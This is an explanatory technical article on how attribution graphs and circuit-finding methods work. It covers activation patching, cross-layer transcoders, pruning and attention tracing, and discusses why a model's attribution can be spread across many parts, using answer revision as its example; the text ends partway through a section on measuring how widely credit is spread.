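# Attribution graphs and language model behaviours with no dominant internal path

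## How language models compute and how circuits are searched for

An attribution graph is a diagram that traces one output of a language model back through the model's internal parts to the words of the prompt. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings. Much of the field is a search for circuits, small sets of parts and connections that carry out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses about circuits. Researchers then test these hypotheses by intervening on the model.

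Some attribution graphs show a few strong paths from prompt to output. Others divide the credit among hundreds or thousands of small contributions, with no chain of parts accounting for most of it. Such a broad graph could mean that the behaviour has no small circuit, that a small circuit exists in units other than those of the graph, or that the scores misstate what each part does. Answer revision, in which a model pauses over, retracts or replaces an answer it has already given, is a hard case for circuit-finding because the term covers several different events.

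### From tokens to output scores

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps separately at each token's position. Every layer adds two terms to the sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step as

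$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP.

Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, averages their vectors using those weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the vector at the current position. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one and compresses the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

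Because the stream is a sum, every component contributes directly to the final logits, and its output remains available to all later components. It is therefore natural to ask how much each component contributed. This structure also creates a great many connections. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov counted 32,491 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

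### Neurons, superposition and sparse features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a circuit, though they seem the obvious choice. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the hypothesis as the claim that models encode far more features than their internal vectors have dimensions.

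Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the component of the two neurons' activations along its direction, with negative values set to zero. When one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5 before being set to zero, so the readout is exact. When two features are both active at strength 1, each reading is only 0.5. This packing works well only if features are rarely active together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, since at least one neuron's value must depend on several features.

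The angles in real models are surely less regular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the original work on the idea, treats the geometry of its small networks as one of the findings least certain to carry over to real models. It states with more confidence that clean and mixed neurons occur side by side in the same layer, both in its toy networks and in real ones, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely mixed.

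Sparse autoencoders are one response. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector $x$ from a much larger dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the vector the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, yet $\epsilon(x)$ still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Attribution graphs usually rely on a variant called a transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing a single vector.

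The apparent size of a circuit can depend heavily on where in a layer one measures. Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters. They found that fewer than 100 nodes, most of them features, explained the majority of its performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Arora and colleagues object that such comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage, because they measure the MLP after it has compressed its result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, they measured neurons just before the compression, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better scoring method, about 200 neurons reproduced the agreement behaviour almost perfectly. Superposition may still be real despite these results.

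### A circuit for one name

The standard example of a circuit involves completing a sentence with a name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over their test sentences. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

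"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traces the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass this signal to heads that steer later attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, then attends to "Mary" and copies it towards the output.

Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which disables a component by replacing its output with a fixed value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on the usual level of the signal, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, in which they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes which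 name it is.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit performs when everything outside it is ablated. When the researchers ablated every other attention head, the 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, keeping 87% of its performance. However, this test left the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task when the researchers removed all MLPs after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore only the attention part of the mechanism.

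Activation patching is a more targeted test. It needs a second, corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in a single respect. For instance, changing the second "John" to "Sally" leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The researcher runs one prompt, saves the internal values, then runs the other prompt with one saved value pasted in and records how the metric changes. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the direction of the paste determines what is tested. Pasting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the preference for "Mary", while pasting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it.

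Restoring a component can recover a behaviour even when corrupting that component does no damage, and the reverse is also possible. If an output requires both component A and component B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not recover it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces the answer. Real models contain arrangements close to this second case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. Ablation alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the name movers hardly matter.

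A successful patch can also lead researchers to claim too much, because it identifies only one way to change the behaviour and, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, others may work equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks researchers to show that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The 26-head circuit meets much of this standard, but it failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues set, which showed that a faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model is able to use. They searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found groups whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09 logits, against an original difference of 3.56.

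### Estimating patching with gradients

Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component or connection, which soon becomes expensive. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

$$\text{score}(a) = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

The first factor is the change in the component's activation between the two prompts. The second is the gradient of the metric $M$ on the clean run, or how steeply $M$ changes with the activation. If an activation would rise by 3 and each unit of increase lowers the logit difference by 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.2. A single backward pass computes all the gradients, so scoring every component takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

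Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, meaning the connections between components. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient is now taken at the input of $v$. Since that input is a sum of earlier outputs, a change in $u$ shifts it by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. The score therefore covers only the influence that $u$ has by way of $v$.

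Circuits made of edges can account for a model's behaviour much better than circuits made of whole components. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. They measured faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes and summarised it as an area with a maximum of 1. When the irrelevant number was high, component circuits in Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.490 and edge circuits reached 0.923.

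Both formulas assume that the metric responds in a straight line, and often it does not. Suppose the metric rises with an activation up to 1 and stays flat beyond that, and suppose the activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Real patching would lower the metric by 1. The gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along the way from one value to the other. Over the stretch from 0 to 5 the average is 0.2, and −5 × 0.2 gives −1, the true effect. Hanna and colleagues built the idea into the edge score:

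$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\right)$$

with $x$ and $x'$ the embedded clean and corrupted prompts and $n$ the number of steps (they used 5). This is still an approximation. In the small example only one activation moved, and there the average is exact. Blending the prompts moves every internal value at once, so the gradients come from states through which a patch to one edge would never take the model.

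The errors are large in practice. Syed and colleagues compared plain edge scores with real patching on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), although the scores recovered known circuits well overall. Hanna and colleagues found that plain scores gave a completely unfaithful circuit for subject–verb agreement until it contained 1,000 edges, and that averaging fixed this. Averaging did not help much on the Mary and John task with the logit difference as metric. Circuits from both kinds of estimate levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching passed 0.8.

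Rough scores may be good enough when a few edges score far higher than the rest, because an error of a factor of two will not change which edges come first. The same error can reorder the whole ranking when hundreds of edges have similar scores, so checking these estimates against real interventions matters most when attribution is broad.

### Three events within answer revision

Every formula above contains a metric, but answer revision has no single obvious one. Suppose a model has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It might then write "Wait", state that the answer was wrong, or give "Canberra". These events don't always occur together, though observers tend to call all of them self-correction. A model can write "Wait" and then reaffirm Sydney, or withdraw Sydney without offering another answer. When asked whether it is sure, it can also switch to Canberra without admitting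 a mistake.

A suitable metric for the pause compares the logit of "Wait" with the logit of the token that would otherwise have continued the text, at the position just after the answer. A metric for retraction has to compare a verdict of "wrong" with a verdict of "right" at the point where the model judges its earlier answer. Subtracting the logit of "Sydney" from that of "Canberra" makes sense only for the choice of a new answer.

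These metrics measure different things because subtraction removes whatever the two options share. A component that raises "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally scores zero on the choice between them, even if it contributes a lot to the pause. Once the model has produced "Wait", the word is part of its input. A graph for the later token "Canberra" treats "Wait" as fixed, so it can show that the word influenced the new answer but not why the model paused.

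Owusu and colleagues used a metric that measures only the choice between answers. They subtracted the logit of the answer that matched the irrelevant number from the logit of the correct answer, and confirmed that the difference fell in all four of their models when the number was present. The models replied with a single letter, so they had no earlier answer to retract and could not pause before answering.

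A logit difference can mislead even when it compares the right pair of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it may improve because the wrong answer has weakened, which can happen when a patch damages the model. In a study of retraction, such damage could be mistaken for a change of answer unless the researcher also checks each logit separately. They are even more wary of all-or-nothing metrics. If many components each push a little towards "Canberra" and the researcher records only whether the answer flipped, the component that happens to carry the total over the threshold appears responsible for the whole change, and a broad attribution looks like a dominant path.

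## How an attribution graph is built and what it omits

An attribution graph explains the logit of a chosen token. Because a logit varies continuously, the graph avoids the distortion of an all-or-nothing metric. The contributions entering each node must also sum to that node's value. This does not hold in an ordinary transformer, because its MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to all their inputs at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds and traces a substitute model in which contributions do add up. It does this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

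### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The substitute begins with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLPs from features that are rarely active. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

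$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction to which one feature responds. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, for instance, an input of 3 gives 3 and an input of 0.8 gives 0. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

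$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature in layer 2 has a separate decoder vector for layer 2 and for each later layer.

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

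Here $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. It must include the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

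The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths in the graph. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, add a new node for every round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. In a pair of example graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the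 cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

A shorter, cross-layer graph can also hide real computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

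### From a rough copy to an exact one

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction gives the replacement model. Errors in early layers feed into later layers and compound. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

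A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for one prompt at a time and call the result a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record every MLP output. They then add the difference between each recorded output and its reconstruction back at the same layer and token position, as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head uses to average the tokens) and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each attention or MLP step, so if the denominators were not frozen, the effect of any one contribution would depend on all the others.

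The local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Both start from the same token vectors. At the first layer, the frozen heads produce the same output as the original heads, and the features plus the error term equal the original MLP output by definition, so the two residual streams are identical going into the second layer. The same argument applies at every layer up to the logits.

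Freezing also makes the contributions additive. A head with fixed weights computes a weighted sum, and normalisation with a fixed denominator multiplies by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, so the input to that threshold is a sum of separate contributions.

However, this match would hold for any transcoder, even an untrained one. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Suppose part of an MLP multiplies two inputs, 2 and 5, to give 10, and the transcoder has a feature that reads only the second input and contributes 7. An error term of 3 makes up the difference. If a researcher now sets the first input to 0, the MLP gives 0, but the local replacement model still gives 10, because its feature ignores the first input and its error term is fixed. The two models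 agree on the prompt but compute the answer differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

### The edges of the graph

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. A feature that is active at three positions has three nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

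$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For two features the weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The source writes a decoder vector at each layer $\ell$ between its own layer and the target's. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ carries that vector to the target's layer and position, and the target's encoder vector measures how much of what arrives lies in its own direction. $J$ adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, including chains of several heads. It leaves out routes through other features, which appear in the graph as paths of more than one step. The input to a feature's threshold is then the sum of its incoming edges:

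$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

One backward pass gives all the edges into a target, so the computation needed to build a graph is proportional to the number of active features.

The gradient scores used in attribution patching are only estimates. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that the direct effects in attribution graphs are exact if attention and normalisation stay fixed. The uncertainty is instead about how well the local replacement model represents the original.

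### A small example, with pruning

Consider a prompt of two tokens with three active features, X, Y and Z, one logit and no error terms.

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feature X | token 1: 2; token 2: 1 | 3 |
| Feature Y | feature X: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5; token 2: 0.5 | 2 |
| Feature Z | token 2: 1 | 1 |
| Logit | feature X: 3 × 2 = 6; feature Y: 2 × (−3) = −6; feature Z: 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 |

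All three features pass their thresholds, so each activation equals its sum. The direct contributions of X and Y to the logit cancel, and Z supplies the net value of 3.

Real graphs are far too large to read in this way. A short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph according to how much every node influences the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. If $P$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of all lengths is

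$$R = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

where $P$ covers paths of one step, $P^2$ paths of two steps, and so on. If the graph has several output tokens, they weight each one by its probability.

In the example, X, Y and Z have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the logit. X also supplies 75% of the input to Y, which adds 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 to X's influence and brings it to 0.7. Y and Z stay at 0.4 and 0.2. One step further back, token 1 has an influence of about 0.47 and token 2 about 0.53. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them, starting from the highest, for as long as their running total stays within a chosen percentage of all influence. The five scores sum to 2.3. With a lenient threshold of 95%, the algorithm keeps X, both tokens and Y, which hold 91% of the total, and removes Z. The remaining edges into the logit are 6 and −6, which cancel, so the pruned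 graph omits the one feature that accounted for the net result.

The influence score for X is also misleading. X adds 6 to the logit directly but subtracts 4.5 through Y (1.5 × −3), for a net effect of 1.5. That is half of Z's effect, although X's influence score is 3.5 times Z's.

Absolute values are still worth using because a ranking by net contribution could miss features with opposing effects. Removing Y, for example, would raise the logit from 3 to 9, so Y has a large effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that would give Y no influence. A ranking by absolute weight is best read as a list of the nodes most involved in an output. To find out which of them account for the result, a reader has to check the signed edges, including those that pruning removed.

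A threshold on total influence also does little to shrink a broad graph. Suppose 1,000 features feed a logit directly. If two account for 40% of the influence each and the other 998 share the remaining 20%, an 80% threshold keeps two features. If every feature accounts for 0.1%, the same threshold keeps 800. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead drops every edge whose absolute value is below a fixed cutoff. In the second graph, a cutoff slightly above the common edge size would delete all 1,000 edges and leave nothing to explain the output.

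By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. In one graph for an acronym, a threshold of 95% kept 236 nodes, 80% kept 55 and 70% kept 27, so a small group of nodes accounted for most of the influence and many others each added a little. Many pruned graphs are much larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

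### An acronym and a state capital

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position. Those features lead to others that promote "DAG" as a whole, and then to the "DAG" logit. Features that respond to being inside an acronym also raise the logit. "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends.

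This account depends on grouping features by hand. Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context, but only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers merged such features into a single supernode, and found that none of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The need for grouping is general. They collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and could not find one feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had divided what looks like a single function, promoting the word "during", among more specific features. Some of the breadth in a graph may come from such divisions.

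They then tested the acronym graph by reversing the sign of each group's activations in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the group that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output until they increased the intervention fivefold. One reason is that this group contained a single feature, while the group for the letter D contained six.

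*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

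The swap is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, but it does not show that this is the only route. The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features. In a multi-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues report both routes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt they examined.

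*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Its published case studies come from that quarter, and even these describe only a small part of the mechanism. Most graphs therefore give no clear explanation, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that a behaviour has no compact mechanism.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

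The influence scores help predict how ablating features affects the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every active feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence over all paths predicted the size of the change better than direct edges did, and both were better predictors than the strength of a feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72.

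A harder test compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same small change. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on the direction of the response and worse still on its size. Long paths are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, even though every edge is exact within the replacement model.

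The interventions behind the case studies are also weaker evidence than they may seem. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed while intervening, so the tests share this limitation with the graphs. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, since it follows from the same linear weights. The tests are more informative about later effects, such as whether inhibiting A, which weakens B, also weakens C and changes the output. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed. Such a result shows that a group of features can change the output, but not how much the group contributed on the unmodified prompt.

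The replacement score measures how much of a graph can be interpreted. All influence in the graph starts at either a token or an error term, and the score is the share that starts at tokens. In the example with X, Y and Z, the score is 1. If the input to Z came from an error term instead of token 2, it would be 0.8. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's direct input comes from something other than error. It was nearly the same for both graphs, at 0.80 and 0.78.

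Path length helps explain why only one of these scores changed much, because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence is still explained after two steps, but only 41% after four.

### Attention, error terms and inactive features

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but this explains very little because it omits how the model found that token. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options and omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that for many prompts this omission makes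 the graphs essentially useless. A graph of a retraction could fail in the same way if the decisive step were attending back to a mistake.

Error nodes leave a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one stops there. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusing. Error nodes can also make the model's computation look more concentrated than it is. Each one combines everything the transcoder missed at a given layer and position, so many small contributions might appear as a single node.

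The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is the reason for the output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but features for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the features for being unable to answer are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Jordan and one about an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works well if the researcher has a good contrasting prompt. Without one, the researcher would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

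Sparse features can also break up a computation that is simple in other units. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain many lookup features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. According to the multi-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues, transcoder training preserves information but not necessarily geometry. A single geometric operation could then appear as many special cases. Lindsey and colleagues also compare a graph to an execution trace, because the graph records how the model computed 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

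### Tracing attention scores

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to recover the missing attention steps. A head decides where to attend by calculating a score for each pair of positions. The query position is the one gathering information, and the key position is one it might gather from. With residual streams $x_q$ and $x_k$ at the two positions, the score is

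$$\text{score}(q, k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Substituting these sums and multiplying out gives

$$\text{score}(q, k) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with a constant or an error}$$

Each term in the double sum corresponds to a pair of features, one at each position. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

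The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. Between features several layers apart, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. They avoided this by placing a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a sum over heads:

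$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions. The matrices $O_h V_h$ describe how head $h$ transforms what it copies.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then removed the features for such names from the key side of the most important heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suggest that other heads normally compensate, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

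Another experiment is closer to the judgement involved in retracting an answer. The researchers asked Haiku to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found no clear evidence that the model worked out the colour of a banana and compared it with the stated one, which they had expected it to do. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one at the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads separated correct from incorrect sums. This suggests that a model can judge an answer to be wrong without first computing the right one, so the circuit that rejects an answer may be separate from the circuit that finds a replacement.

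Attention scores can depend on many pairs of features, just as an output can depend on many paths through the graph. In a variant of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" interacted with features for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Several other pairs also contributed.

A score still does not fully explain an attention pattern, because positions compete for a fixed total of attention. If two positions each have a score of 3, each receives half. If one score rises to 5, the other position's share falls to about 12%, though its own score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but have no automatic way to identify the ones that mattered. Error nodes also limit what they can trace. For the question about the Second World War, they found features marking the correct option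 and confirmed by intervention that these guide attention, but they could not fully trace how the model had computed those features because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

The new method is also somewhat less precise than the old one. Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream do not replace the MLPs as transcoders do, so attributions through MLPs are no longer linear. They depend on gradients again and may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

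### Open tools and later graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, for building graphs of open models, and an interactive website hosted by Neuronpedia. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site by the time of the multi-organisation review. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically. They also trained a set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. This worked, but it did not make the graphs easier to trace, as the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

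Training a cross-layer transcoder used to be a serious obstacle for groups outside the large laboratories. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released a library to do this and trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores for the original example graphs, but the models and prompts were different. The library makes the method much easier to use, but it still freezes attention, which is the method's main gap.

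*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends attribution graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. Sentence-level graphs could be useful for studying answer revision, which often happens over several tokens.

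Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their results show that a feature's share of influence may be a poor measure of its importance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". In models that succeed, features for "accountant" are already active and promote "an", but they carry only a modest share of the influence between the prompt and the output. The researchers suggest that much of the rest passes through features that promote both "a" and "an". Lindsey and colleagues likewise found that many active features in Haiku have obvious but necessary roles, such as registering that a prompt is about numbers.

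The features with the modest share of influence were still important to the choice. Setting them to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and multiplying them by five improved performance in cases where the models had failed. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not produce this improvement. A graph can therefore be broad largely because it includes computation that both possible answers require, while a small group of features with little of the total influence helps decide between them.

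## Why attribution can be spread with no dominant path

### Measuring how widely credit is spread

One measure of breadth is the participation ratio, which turns a list of contributions into an effective number of contributors. For contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

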